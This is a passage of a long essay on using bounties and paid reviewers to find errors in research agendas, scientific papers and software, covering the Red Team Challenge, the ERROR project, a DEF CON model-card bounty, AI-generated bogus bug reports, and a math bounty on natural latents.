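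None of this shows how an expert would respond to $50 for criticising a research plan. The students in Haifa had already turned up and could all attempt the questions, whereas a bounty has to reach one of the few people able to find the flaw. Differences between students also mattered a great deal in the test. A reanalysis by Rydval and Ortmann, quoted on the blog Decision Science News, found that median scores differed by at most 13 answers between pay levels. Within the 1-shekel group, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was just as large.

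Older experiments that Gneezy and Rustichini review are more useful for deciding how to treat critics who write in. People who expected payment for results lost interest in the task, but people who learned of a reward only after finishing did not. Praise raised interest, and telling people that most others had solved the same puzzle lowered it. A sponsor could therefore send critics small sums as an unannounced thank-you, and take some care when telling a critic that her objection is already familiar.

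### How many critics are enough

When several critics compete for one prize, each new rival lowers the others' chance of winning. Economists have often concluded that contests should be small, and in some models the ideal number of contestants is two. A small contest also gives the organiser fewer entries to evaluate. But a larger field is more likely to include somebody who thinks of an unusual answer.

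*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) measured both effects on TopCoder, a platform where skilled programmers compete to write algorithms. TopCoder gave the same problem to several groups of different sizes at once, so the researchers could compare 9,661 contests on 645 problems. An earlier draft, *Parallel Search, Incentives and Problem Type*, describes groups of 15 to 20 direct competitors.

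Adding competitors generally lowered scores, which fits the idea that people try less hard when they are less likely to win. But the best score in a group fell less than the rest. The loss of effort outweighed the benefit of more competitors on problems that drew on a single field, but the best score rose with group size when problems drew on several fields and nobody could say in advance which approach would work. Uncertainty also made extra rivals less discouraging.

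A simple calculation shows why a large field can be worth having. If each of *n* critics independently has a chance *p* of finding a flaw, then

P(at least one finds it) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each critic has a 5% chance of finding the flaw, at least one of five critics will find it 23% of the time, and at least one of twenty will find it 64% of the time. If the larger field discourages critics so much that each one's chance falls to 3%, twenty critics will still find it 46% of the time. They would do worse than the original five only if each one's chance fell below about 1.3%.

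By analogy, a sponsor who wants one proof checked might do best to hire two good mathematicians, but an open call makes more sense for finding out whether a whole agenda rests on a mistake, because the sponsor cannot tell whether a mathematician, an economist or a programmer will have the answer. The analogy is limited because TopCoder can score programs objectively, while every extra criticism takes the sponsor time to read. Critics who have all read the same report are also not independent, as ARC found when many entrants sent versions of one idea.

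Competition also can't explain why Maxwell heard from nobody, because a standing offer on a profile page has no visible competitors. In the AI Alignment Prize, the number of entries fell even as the average payment per entry rose. Most bounties on alignment agendas have struggled to increase the number of critics from two to twenty.

### What silence is worth as evidence

A sponsor may read too much into an unclaimed bounty. The commenter who recommended leaderboards proposed raising the bounty on an alignment proposal until "you have a quite strong signal that a proposal might be workable". In *Security Mindset*, elspood was more cautious about a bounty for information about rogue AI projects, saying that if nobody claimed even a billion dollars, that would be "some evidence" that no such project was under way.

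Everything depends on how likely someone was to claim the bounty if there was something to find. Suppose a sponsor thinks there is an 80% chance that an agenda has a fatal flaw, and will pay only for a fatal flaw, so that a sound agenda never leads to a payment. Let *c* be the chance that, if the flaw exists, somebody finds it and successfully claims the money. By Bayes' rule,

P(flawed, given no claim) = 0.8(1 − *c*) ÷ [0.8(1 − *c*) + 0.2]

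If 80 of 100 agendas like this are flawed and *c* is 10%, critics claim 8 bounties. Of the 92 agendas left, 72 are flawed, so an agenda with an unclaimed bounty has about a 78% chance of being flawed, barely below the original 80%. If *c* is instead 90%, critics claim 72 bounties, and only 8 of the remaining 28 agendas are flawed, or about 29%.

| Chance that someone claims the bounty if there is a flaw | Chance that an unclaimed agenda is flawed |
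|---|---|
| 1% | 79.8% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 29% |
| 99% | 4% |

Maxwell's offer probably belongs near the top of the table, so the fact that it attracted no one is almost no evidence that his views were right.

A sponsor can move down the table to some extent by offering more money. But for a claim to succeed, a capable critic has to see the offer, decide to work on it, find the flaw, submit it and persuade the judge. If each step has an 80% chance once the previous one has happened, *c* is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An unclaimed bounty then lowers the chance of a flaw only from 80% to 73%.

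A larger bounty makes critics more likely to notice the offer and keep looking, but it does not make the judge better at recognising a sound objection. If a sponsor would wrongly reject half of the fatal objections, *c* cannot exceed 50%, and an unclaimed bounty cannot lower the chance of a flaw below 67%, however large the award. If the judge also pays the award, a very large one may make them less willing to accept a claim. The commenter's proposal is therefore most convincing where critics can prove they are right, as with a counterexample to a precise statement, and least convincing under a change-of-mind standard.

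In software, *c* can be high. By elspood's estimate, probably no more than a few complex programs could go a year under a million-dollar bounty without a payout. This is a guess based on twenty years in the industry, but it suggests that surviving such a bounty would be good evidence that a program is secure. Software has many trained attackers, and an attack either works or it doesn't. Research agendas have few potential critics, most of whom are busy with agendas of their own. Earlier in the same discussion, a commenter warned that breakers might run out of ideas and that people would mistake this for a win by the builders.

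The calculation also assumes that nobody collects the bounty on a sound agenda. Many sponsors also pay critics for pointing out small gaps or asking for clarifications, so even a sound agenda may lead to payments. Suppose *c* is 90% but critics would also win money on 30% of sound agendas. Of the 20 sound agendas in the example, 14 now go unclaimed, along with 8 flawed ones, so the chance that an unclaimed agenda is flawed rises from 29% to 36%. Sponsors who want to learn from an unclaimed bounty should therefore offer a separate prize for fatal flaws.

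A sponsor can try to measure *c* by planting errors. If critics report only three of ten planted mistakes in a long proof, they probably also miss many accidental ones that are similarly hard to spot. Maxwell did something like this when he posted proposals with flaws he already knew about. Readers often failed to mention those flaws, so their silence about the rest of a proposal was weak evidence that it was sound. The method suits proofs better than whole agendas, because it is hard to plant the kind of mistaken premise that an author overlooks. Critics may also resent working on a fake error.

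Maxwell suggested a leaderboard showing how many days each proposal had gone unbroken. Days are a poor measure, because a proposal that nobody reads can stay unbroken for years. A record of who had tried to break the proposal, for how many hours and by what methods would be much better evidence. A sponsor could get such a record by paying a few readers a fixed fee to list the steps they checked, whether or not they found anything wrong.

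## Paying for errors in published science and in software, 2020–2026

### The Red Team Challenge

In 2020 a group of psychologists hired readers in much this way. Before submitting a finished manuscript to a journal, Nicholas Coles and three co-authors let five strangers look for mistakes in any part of the project. Lakens and Tiokhin (2020) describe the trial in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)*. They helped organise it, so this is another account by the sponsors.

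Coles's study tested whether people feel happier when they smile because of the smile itself or because someone has told them that smiling makes people happy. The organisers advertised for critics on social media and on Lakens's blog, and 22 people volunteered. They ranged from established scientists to a student from Brazil, according to *Successful test with ‘red team’ for criticism on research plan* in Cursor, the news site of Lakens's university in Eindhoven. The organisers chose five at random, one each for the psychology of emotion, research design, statistics, and whether someone else could rerun the analysis and get the same numbers, plus a wildcard. The team had three weeks and full access to the materials, data and code.

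Each member received $200 whatever they found. In *Get your research project reviewed by the Red Team* (2020), the organisers also promised to give $100 to a charity for every new "critical problem", up to $2,000 in all. They admitted that "critical" was subjective and left the decision to a neutral arbiter, the psychologist Ruben Arslan. By Arslan's account, a colleague asked him partly because he had been sceptical of the colleague's research plans at a conference. That was a sensible reason to choose him, since it made him harder to accuse of favouritism.

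In *Bug Bounty Program*, Arslan recalls putting up an anonymous form for reporting errors in his papers. It drew only one submission, but that was a good one and led to a published correction. He then set aside half of a small open-science grant to pay people who found mistakes in his work.

The Red Team sent in 107 reports. Arslan read them and the authors' replies, and concluded that the reports contained 18 separate critical issues, which he graded.

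| Kind of issue | Donation for each | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Major: it might invalidate a conclusion | $100 | 5 |
| Minor: others might not be able to reproduce a computation | $20 | 3 |
| Minor: the authors could fix it without much work | $10 | 10 |

Lakens and Tiokhin give the number of major errors and the total donation of $660, from which the split between the two minor grades can be calculated. Lakens told Cursor that there were six critical errors, but six at $100 each would leave only $60 for the other twelve, which were worth at least $120 in total at a minimum of $10 each.

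Two of the five major errors were limitations of a key manipulation, meaning something the researchers changed to see its effect. Coles and his co-authors had not known about either limitation. The other three errors were a poor calculation of how many participants the study needed, a wrongly reported statistical test, and missing information about the sample. Lakens also told Cursor that the people instructing the participants knew the purpose of the study, which can influence the results. Coles and his co-authors held the manuscript back and began a new study to address some of the criticism.

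The fees and donations came to $1,660, or about $92 for each critical issue and $332 for each major one. Team members worked an average of 12 hours each, so they earned about $17 an hour. This is low pay for an expert, but the members could count on it, whereas entrants in ARC's contest had a 72% chance of earning nothing.

The organisers paid for time because they worried that the team might find very little. In interviews afterwards, team members said that the donations had not motivated them much and that they were happy to look for errors for decent pay. Lakens concluded that the bonus might be unnecessary. That may be true of people who volunteer for such a project, but the bonus went to charity, so the trial did not test the effect of a personal bonus. Donating the bonus also made it easier to replace the advertised flat rate with Arslan's scale. At the flat rate, 18 critical problems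 would have raised $1,800, nearly three times what the scale produced, and critics who had expected to keep the money would probably have complained.

The organisers had also considered making the critics co-authors. They rejected the idea because a co-author who criticised the paper too severely could make it unpublishable and so lose the reward. A sponsor who offers critics of an agenda a job or a share in the next paper creates the same conflict of interest.

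Peer reviewers usually have to assess whether a paper is new and important as well as whether it is correct. In *The Red Team Challenge (Part 4)* (2020), one team member writes that they did not have to judge novelty or importance this time, because the work obviously mattered to the authors, who were paying for the review. This lets a good statistician or programmer review a paper from a field they do not know. With a research agenda, it would also discourage reviewers from objecting that the agenda is not worth pursuing, which is sometimes the most valuable objection.

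Lakens and Tiokhin firmly conclude only that such a review can be done. Nobody gave the same manuscript to ordinary peer reviewers or opened it to a public bounty, so the trial cannot show that a hired team finds more errors than either alternative would. The review also came late, and Lakens and Tiokhin would have preferred the team to criticise each step from the start, when a better manipulation would have required some thought instead of another study.

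### ERROR and the published literature

Arslan then helped Malte Elson and Ian Hussey of the University of Bern run a larger programme, Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research (ERROR), which they launched in February 2024 to check 100 influential papers over four years. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* describes the case Elson uses to explain why. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper that governments cited in support of austerity. Three years later a student, Thomas Herndon, tried to reproduce it for a class assignment and discovered that a spreadsheet had included only 15 of the 20 countries in a key calculation. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the mistake but maintained their overall conclusion. Elson complains that nobody would have found the mistake if Herndon had picked a different paper.

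ERROR looks for psychology papers published since January 2015 that other researchers cite heavily and continuously, because errors in those do the most damage. It then asks the authors for permission and for their data and code. A reviewer compares the code with the description in the paper, checks whether the statistics support the conclusions, and looks for inaccurate citations.

| | Payment in Swiss francs |
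|---|---|
| Reviewer, for checking the paper | up to 1,000 |
| Reviewer, bonus that rises with the severity of the errors | up to 2,500 |
| Authors, for answering questions and supplying data | 250 |
| Authors, if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none | 250 more |

The biggest bonuses are for errors that lead to a retraction or a major correction. Reviewers who are paid by severity have a reason to exaggerate, but the biggest bonuses require a formal notice in a journal, so somebody else has to agree. The extra 250 francs for authors can hardly make up for the embarrassment of a serious error, but authors also receive it when the reviewer finds small mistakes, so they lose nothing by admitting those.

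The design's weak point is that it requires authors' consent. By August 2024 the team had selected 134 papers but obtained consent for only 17. Few of the other authors replied. Some had lost the data and others had legal reasons for not sharing it. Elson explained in *The ERROR project*, a letter published by a statistics blog in 2025, that the rule was partly practical, because reviewers need the data, and partly meant to make the programme tolerable to other researchers. He accepted that it excludes many highly cited papers. The remaining papers are probably better than average, since authors who kept their files in order and do not mind a stranger reading them are likely to have been careful.

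Reviewers were scarce too. Hussey thought a reviewer might need more technical knowledge than the authors, because it helps to know where errors usually occur. People with the right skills are often doctoral students or junior researchers, who may later need a job from the person whose paper they are criticising. Alignment research is a much smaller field than psychology, so junior critics there are even more likely to encounter the person they criticised again.

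In the first review, in May 2024, Russ Poldrack of Stanford found only minor errors in a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel. Wessel responded by writing a simulation, which he used to estimate a 96% chance that his data still contained at least one undiscovered error. A favourable review by a good reader therefore doesn't prove that a paper is free of errors, but it is much stronger evidence than an unclaimed bounty, because the reviewer is known to have checked the paper.

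Soon after ERROR published its first review, The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reported that twelve more were under way. By the time of Elson's letter in July 2025, fourteen months after the first review, ERROR had published only four in total. To reach 100 in four years, it would need to publish about one every two weeks.

One of the four papers, by Hehman and colleagues (2018), had a major error that affected a core conclusion. Four papers are too few to show much about how common such errors are in the rest of psychology. Even if these four were a random sample of papers whose authors consent, the true proportion with such an error could be anywhere from about 1% to 80%.

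The programme also aims to find out whether checking is worth the money. Elson argues that funders lose twice when research is flawed, because they pay for that research and miss the chance to fund something better. In *ERЯOR*, the summary of a 2026 talk, Elson, Hussey and colleagues add a further loss, the grants that later researchers win by building on the flawed result. The programme's budget of 250,000 francs comes to 2,500 per planned review. If one review in four finds a major error, each major error costs 10,000 francs to find, which is probably much less than the cost of a follow-up study. If only one in a hundred does, each costs 250,000 francs to find.

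Readers of the blog suggested that an author could plant a mistake, tip off a friend and split the bonus. Arslan replied that ERROR does not let authors nominate their own papers or choose reviewers. Elson added that the author would have to damage a paper, wait years for it to become influential, and then sacrifice it for a few thousand francs. This defence depends on the long delay and the reputation at stake. Neither applies when a sponsor pays people to find gaps in a week-old plan posted under a pseudonym, although a sponsor paying with their own money would have little to gain from such fraud.

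### What a research agenda could borrow

Both programmes choose their readers instead of making an open call, and pay them for their time as well as their findings. An alignment researcher could already do the same. Suppose Marta, with her $1,000 and her plan for AI systems that people can switch off, hires three readers at $200 each, pays an arbiter $200 and keeps $200 for bonuses. At the Red Team's pace, she would get 36 hours of reading, but she would lose the chance that a stranger would see the flaw at once.

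She could also adopt the neutral arbiter. Arslan read each report together with the authors' answer and judged whether the answer was good enough. That is easier than finding the problem, so he did not have to know more about smiling than Coles did. Using an arbiter also takes the decision away from the person with the most to lose. In a small field, though, nearly everyone qualified to arbitrate has a research agenda of their own or has worked with the sponsor.

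Marta has nothing for reviewers to rerun. A reviewer for ERROR can run a paper's code on its data and compare the result with the published number. If the two differ, there is an error, and the only remaining question is how much it matters. Marta's theorem can be checked almost as conclusively, because her proof either divides by a probability that can be zero or does not. Her training method does not exist yet, so a reviewer who doubts that it will work can only offer a forecast that differs from hers.

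However, the contrast is less sharp than it looks. The Red Team's most serious findings included limitations of the experimental manipulation, which rerunning code would not reveal. Arslan could grade them because the manuscript stated what the manipulation was supposed to show. Objections to an agenda can be graded in a similar way if the agenda states what each step must provide for the next. Marta's third step needs a system that is useful and has a score of zero. If an objector argues that good work lowers the chance of shutdown and so always has a negative score, an arbiter can see that the second step no longer provides what the third needs, even though the theorem is still true.

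A severity scale for an agenda could be based on the same idea. The top grade would go to an objection showing that a later step would lack what it needs, a lower one to an objection that Marta can answer by adding an assumption, and the lowest to a complaint about an unclear passage. The arbiter would still have to decide whether a proposed repair works, which can be a research problem. It would help to freeze the text during the review. Unlike a published paper, an agenda can be revised while critics are reading it, and its owner could then truthfully say that an objection no longer applies.

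ERROR's rule for choosing targets may also be worth copying. Researchers who volunteer for criticism are probably not the ones who need it most, so a funder could instead commission reviews of the agendas with the most money and people. In 2024, ERROR's founders were seeking a grant to extend their programme to AI research.

### Bounties on a model's documentation

At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2024, a group called AI Village ran a bounty in which it gave participants a language model and its model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how it should behave. It paid for flaw reports that showed where the card was wrong or incomplete. Participants could check the card against the model itself, which is not possible with plans for future models.

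After half a day of judging, the organisers raised the bounty tenfold, to $500, for a report showing that the card needed a change, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*. They also added a $50 award for finding a single valid prompt that made the model violate the card. They then rejudged all the earlier reports under the new terms and paid more than twenty bounties. Most of these were for prompts that got round the model's safeguards, so the organisers made such prompts ineligible for the $50 award from then on, though they could still earn $500 as part of a case for changing the card.

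The main reason was statistical. A language model does not give the same answer every time, and a model card can be accurate even if the model sometimes misbehaves. If a model behaves properly 99% of the time, someone who tries prompts at random will see a failure after 100 attempts on average. The organisers learn almost nothing from that failure. To show that the card is wrong, a participant has to identify a kind of prompt on which the model fails systematically.

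Suppose the card implies a failure rate of 1%, and a participant suspects that the model handles questions about medicine doses badly. She writes 50 varied questions and the model fails on five. If the card were right, she would expect about one failure in every two such sets, and the chance of five or more in one set would be about one in 7,000. The judges should change the card. But if she had tested 100 topics and reported only the worst, the chance of five or more failures on at least one topic would be about 1.5%, so the judges also need to know what else she tried. They could settle this by testing the model on 50 new questions about medicine doses.

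This kind of evidence takes longer to produce than a single prompt, which helps to explain the higher bounty. The organisers had also deliberately put few details in the card, so that participants could find omissions as well as false statements. They admitted that this was very hard and that they weren't sure anyone had done it before. Many participants were using the event's web page, which was fine for one example but awkward for hundreds of prompts. Beginners could find a bad output but needed far more time to turn it into an argument. The $50 award was for them, because AI Village also wanted the event to be a fun introduction for newcomers.

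Under the original terms, two very different amounts of work evidently earned the same payment. ARC dealt with a similar problem by paying honourable mentions of $1,000, while AI Village discovered the problem only when the reports came in. Changing terms halfway through can be unfair to people who have already submitted, so judging every report again was the right response. This was practical after half a day, but it would have been a serious burden with 341 essays and two readers for each, as in the effective altruism contest.

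Under AI Village's standard, a participant won $500 if the organisers had to change a document, and anybody can later check whether they did. An agenda's owner could likewise pay for objections that force a correction to the written plan, instead of paying for a change of mind. This could fail if the plan is too vague to need correcting. AI Village also paid critics for finding omissions, which gave them a reason to point out vagueness.

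### Bogus reports and repeated ones

Half a day of reports from one conference was manageable. An open bounty on the internet can receive reports from anyone at any hour, and language models now let people write them with almost no effort. This ended the bounty for reporting security flaws in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data.

Daniel Stenberg, who created cURL, had complained for several years about the falling quality of the reports before the project suspended its bounty from 1 February 2026. According to Hackaday, the bogus reports were long and alarming and appeared to give clear instructions for an attack, but none of the flaws in the examples Stenberg published proved real when a knowledgeable developer examined them. Developers needed much longer to read a report than the seconds a model took to write it, and they often had to deal with an angry reply from the sender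 afterward. The graphics software project Mesa had trouble with similar submissions from people who did not understand software development.

Writing a convincing report of a security flaw used to take hours and some skill, so older bounties could rely on a convincing report as a sign that the sender had found something. Once a model can produce the same text without finding anything, the reader has to check the substance of every report. The bounty makes this worse because a sender who spends one minute on a report can profit from even a tiny chance of payment.

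A sponsor cannot count on avoiding the problem by offering little or no money. Knuth pays only $2.56, and he too had to stop reading new reports. His problem was mostly repetition, and Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #7* (2026) points out that he did not call most of the reported mistakes imaginary. When hundreds of readers give the same book to similar models, the models are likely to report many of the same errors.

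An up-to-date list of known errors prevents many repeat reports, but reports of invented flaws need a different remedy because submitters can always make up new ones.

### Language models that find real errors

By 2026 there was good evidence that some machine-written criticism had value, so a sponsor who refused all of it to stop the flood would lose useful criticism. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), the economists Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested how well language models detect errors in papers that evaluate government policies. AI systems can now write such papers from start to finish, in numbers that nobody could check by hand, and the two wanted to know whether other AI systems could check them.

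They drew up a classification of research errors and measured recall, the share of errors that a model detects. About eighteen months earlier, the first models trained to reason at length had a recall of around 30%. By February 2026, the best models had a recall of about 83%, and in July one model reached 99%. The lowest price for 50% recall fell about 90-fold in a year.

The figure of 99% comes from test cases with a single error each, on a benchmark that the economists built themselves. Published papers may contain several mistakes at once, or kinds that are not in the classification. For a sponsor, recall is also only half of what matters. The other half is precision, the share of reported errors that are real:

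precision = real errors reported ÷ all errors reported

If a model reports 99 of 100 real errors along with 900 imaginary ones, its recall is 99% and its precision is about 10%. An author who wants a correct paper may be glad to read all 999 reports, especially if the errors are serious, but a volunteer who maintains free software and receives such lists from many strangers has good reason to stop reading. A model can therefore have high recall in a benchmark even if the reports cURL receives are worthless. The quality of reports also depends on who sends them, because a careful person would test each suspected flaw before submitting it.

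Models have found errors outside benchmarks too. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports that AI agents are proving good at finding faults in papers and reference databases that are decades old. Even in its article on cURL, Hackaday had no doubt that some of the reports still arriving were valid.

A dispute in economics shows what can happen when nobody independent grades the findings. An anonymous auditor, or several, used AI tools to examine 138 papers by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, whose estimates of inequality feature in arguments for taxing wealth. Pielke's *The Coming Replication Revolution* recounts that the audit listed 147 serious problems, which it classed as 53 major defects and 94 major contested choices. None overturned a paper's core result, but the audit concluded that the size of the headline figures often did not hold up. Zucman called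 the audit an "AI hit job" and noted that it came six days before a California vote on a tax on billionaires.

When Arslan went through the Red Team's 107 reports, he kept 18 as separate critical issues and called five of them major. No comparable judge had sorted the 147 items on the Saez and Zucman list after hearing the authors' side, so that total means little. Nearly two thirds of the items were choices on which economists may reasonably differ. The auditors published their findings but not their code or data, so other people could not easily repeat the work. They also chose their own target, whereas ERROR picks papers by a public rule, which makes it harder to accuse of a political motive.

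Pielke takes no side in the dispute and is enthusiastic about the tools. He has used them to replicate published work, and argues that a well-written paper already contains the instructions a model needs: the data, the methods, and results to compare with its own. He still thinks an expert has to evaluate the output. His argument also implies that models will be less help with a research agenda, which has no results to reproduce. A model can look for contradictions between an agenda's steps or search for earlier work on the same idea, but if it predicts that the plan will fail, nobody can check that prediction by rerunning an analysis.

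### Keeping triage affordable

Hackaday's readers suggested charging a small fee for each report, which the project would refund unless the report was worthless. If *p* is the chance that a report wins, and a careless sender loses the fee whenever it does not, the sender can expect

gain per report = *p* × bounty − (1 − *p*) × fee

A careless sender with a 1% chance of winning $500 gains $5 per report on average when there is no fee and loses $4.90 when the fee is $10. A careful reporter with a 30% chance of winning, who would lose the fee only one time in ten, still gains $149 on average. The fee therefore deters the careless sender and hardly affects the careful reporter. If the bounty is $10,000, however, the fee has to be more than $100 to deter the careless sender. One reader raised this objection and added that a fee large enough to work would put off people who find a flaw by chance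 and cannot afford to report it.

Most bounties on alignment agendas are small, so a fee of a dollar or two could be enough. But these bounties already attract few critics, and asking someone to pay before pointing out a mistake may seem even more insulting than a tiny reward. The fee also gives the sponsor an incentive to call reports worthless. Giving the collected fees to charity, another suggestion from Hackaday's readers, would remove that incentive.

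A sponsor can also treat submitters differently according to their reputation. One reader proposed charging only for the first few reports from an account, and another would stop charging after a successful one. Banned users would then have to pay again if they opened new accounts, while regular contributors would pay nothing. A sponsor could apply the same principle without fees by limiting newcomers to one open report at a time. But these methods depend on people submitting repeatedly. A software project may hear from the same researcher for years, whereas a critic of an alignment agenda may have one good objection and no history. Sponsors open bounties to the public in the hope of reaching such critics. Choosing reviewers in advance, as the Red Team's organisers did, is the strictest way to select by reputation.

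Asking for shorter submissions deters nobody. Suppose a sponsor receives 100 criticisms, of which five are worth having, and each takes half an hour to read. Reading them all takes 50 hours. If critics first send two sentences, which take two minutes to read, and the sponsor asks 20 of them for more, the total is about 13 hours. The sponsor will sometimes turn away a good objection that sounds dull in two sentences. If language models raise the number of submissions to 1,000 without adding any good ones, and the sponsor still asks a fifth of the critics for more, the reading takes ten times as long, about 133 hours, compared with 500 hours to read everything in full.

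A short report is most useful if it contains something that can be checked. A software project can ask for a test that makes the program fail, and run it before anyone reads the explanation. A mathematician can ask for a numerical counterexample to a theorem. In both cases, it hardly matters whether a person or an AI model wrote the report. For the premise of a research agenda, the best substitute may be to ask which step fails, in what situation, and why the obvious fix does not help. A model can answer these questions with plausible nonsense, but a reader will usually recognise it faster than in ten pages.

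Before opening a bounty, sponsors can also run the best available models on the plan themselves, correct what is wrong and publish the remaining objections as known. Strangers then have less to gain by running the same checks. The sponsor pays for the computing once instead of paying critics for its results, and can reserve the bounty for what the models missed. This is most promising for proofs, code and calculations. With a whole agenda, the sponsor would still have to read a long list of plausible objections and decide which are right.

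## A bounty on one mathematical claim: natural latents, 2025–2026

An objection is easiest to judge when it targets a precise mathematical claim. In April 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell, who study when different minds can share concepts, offered $500 for a proof of one such claim about what they call natural latents. This was mainly an information bounty, because it paid for help, but they said they might pay part of it for a counterexample. Over the next sixteen months they published a false proof, two outsiders refuted it, and Lorell produced a proof that a computer could check.

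### When one mind's concepts fit into another's

ARC's contest was about how to train a reporter that translates an AI's conclusions into human terms. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell ask when such a translation is possible. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have learned separate models of the same environment. Alice could be a person and Bob an AI. The models make identical predictions about everything observable but may use different latents. A latent is a quantity a model uses to explain its data without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin.

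Suppose the data come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent L is a stochastic natural latent if three quantities are small:

- I(X₁;X₂|L), the information that X₁ still gives about X₂ to someone who knows L. If this mediation error is small, L accounts for nearly everything the two parts have in common.
- I(L;X₂|X₁), what X₂ adds about L for someone who has already seen X₁.
- I(L;X₁|X₂), what X₁ adds for someone who has already seen X₂. If both of these redundancy errors are small, either part alone reveals almost as much about L as the two together.

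A deterministic natural latent must also have a small mediation error, but H(L|X₁) and H(L|X₂) replace the redundancy errors. H(L|X₁) is the uncertainty that remains about L once X₁ is known, and H(L|X₂) is the same for X₂. Both must be small, so each part alone must nearly determine L. Uncertainty is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip.

In an example with three fair coins, X₁ shows the first and second coins and X₂ shows the first and third, so they share only the first coin. The table gives the errors, in bits, of four possible latents.

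| L | Mediation error | Redundancy errors | Uncertainty about L after X₁, after X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shared coin | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The shared coin and a fourth coin that nobody sees | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| A constant, which carries no information | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A copy of X₁ | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

The second latent is stochastic but not deterministic, because neither part of the data gives any information about the unseen coin. Dropping that coin gives the first latent, which is both. Whenever the three stochastic errors are exactly zero, one can similarly drop the irrelevant noise to get a latent that is both.

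Small errors make this harder. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are each a thousand flips of the same coin, and L is its chance of heads, written to twenty binary digits, with every value equally likely. The mediation error is zero, since someone who knows L learns nothing about the second thousand flips from the first. Once the first thousand are known, the second thousand add only about half a bit of information about L. But a thousand flips supply only about 4.4 of the 20 bits in L, so more than 15 bits remain uncertain. Rounding L removes most of that uncertainty, but the rounded value no longer fully explains why the two sets of flips resemble each other. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* gives a similar example, in which a thousand rolls of a die determine its bias to reasonable precision. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that any pair of variables with a stochastic natural latent also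 has a deterministic one that is nearly as good.

Deterministic latents make translation simple. Suppose Alice's latent M has a small mediation error, and either part of the data nearly settles Bob's latent R. By standard rules of information theory,

H(R|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂)

*Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* describes M as containing essentially everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, and R is something they have in common. If each term on the right is 0.01 bits, someone who knows Alice's latent has at most 0.03 bits of uncertainty about Bob's. *Natural Latents* (2025) claims that, without further constraints, the natural latent conditions are the most general ones that guarantee such a translation.

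The inequality holds whether or not the conjecture is true. The conjecture matters because Bayesian agents may well use latents that the data do not determine, and Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know whether ignoring those latents would lose anything.

### What the $500 was for

The bounty, posted on 21 April 2025, asked for a proof that if a stochastic natural latent exists with errors of at most ε, a deterministic one exists with errors of at most roughly ε. A bound of 2ε or 3ε would be fine, and anything much larger would be a judgement call. The bound had to hold for large errors as well as small ones and fall to zero as ε does. A counterexample might earn part of the money, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out similar claims.

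These terms left far less to the sponsors' judgment than Christiano's request for evidence that his approach was doomed, but they still left some room for argument. One reader described a hidden fair coin and two noisy reports of it, with the noise correlated so that the reports agree about 90% of the time. The hidden coin's largest stochastic error is about 0.09 bits. Each of the seven deterministic latents the reader listed had an error more than five times as large.

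The reader had first relied on two language models for the numbers. Another participant noticed a false statement in the argument, which turned out to be the reader's own mistake, and the reader then wrote code by hand that confirmed the figures. But the conjecture is only that some good latent exists, so a counterexample has to rule out every possible latent. Someone replying in the discussion tried one that was not on the list, "both reports are heads", and the error fell to about 2.5 times the original.

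On 6 May Wentworth and Lorell added a "$500 + $500" bounty on redunds, variables that satisfy the redundancy conditions whether or not they satisfy mediation. They wanted a proof that any two variables have a maximal redund, one that the data nearly determine and that contains nearly all the information in every other redund. A good enough proof would also settle the first conjecture and so earn the second $500. They said they might divide the money among people who posted important intermediate steps, which gave critics a reason to share unfinished work.

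One reader thought the new claim was false as stated and proposed a counterexample with a thousand independent pairs of coins, in which the second coin of each pair is a noisy copy of the first. For any one pair, a copy of the first coin may count as a redund with an error just inside the limit. A maximal redund would have to contain all thousand copies, so its error would be about a thousand times the limit. The reader had not ruled out another variable that avoids this larger error, and suggested allowing more error when there is more shared information.

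### The sponsors' proof and its missing step

Wentworth and Lorell thought they had solved the first problem themselves. On 22 August 2025 they published *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists") and closed the bounty. They wrote that they had spent most of the previous four months on the problem.

The proof changes a stochastic latent into a deterministic one in three stages. It first replaces L with a resampled latent L′. For the biased coin, this means discarding the true bias and drawing a new one at random, with each possible bias weighted by its probability given X₂. The proof then improves the latent until no error can fall without another rising. Finally, it merges latent values that give the same predictions.

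Because L′ depends only on X₂, one of its redundancy errors is exactly zero. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, argued that the other is at most 9ε. They first reduced the problem to tiny errors. If a model reveals L only one time in a thousand and a blank otherwise, every error becomes a thousand times smaller and the ratios between errors stay the same, so it is enough to prove the limit for tiny errors. For these, they replaced the exact measure with the square of an ordinary distance between probability distributions. They got from one of the distributions being compared to the other in three steps of length √ε, so the distance was at most 3√ε and its square at most 9ε.

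That replacement is accurate only if the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1. Shrinking them brings their difference close to zero but leaves their ratio unchanged. Suppose an outcome has probability 0.5 in one distribution and 0.01 in the other. The exact error is then about 1.8 times the approximate one. After a thousandfold shrinking, the probabilities are 0.0005 and 0.00001 and the factor is about 2.0, so the approximation has not improved. If the second probability starts at one in a million instead of 0.01, the factor after shrinking is about 6.

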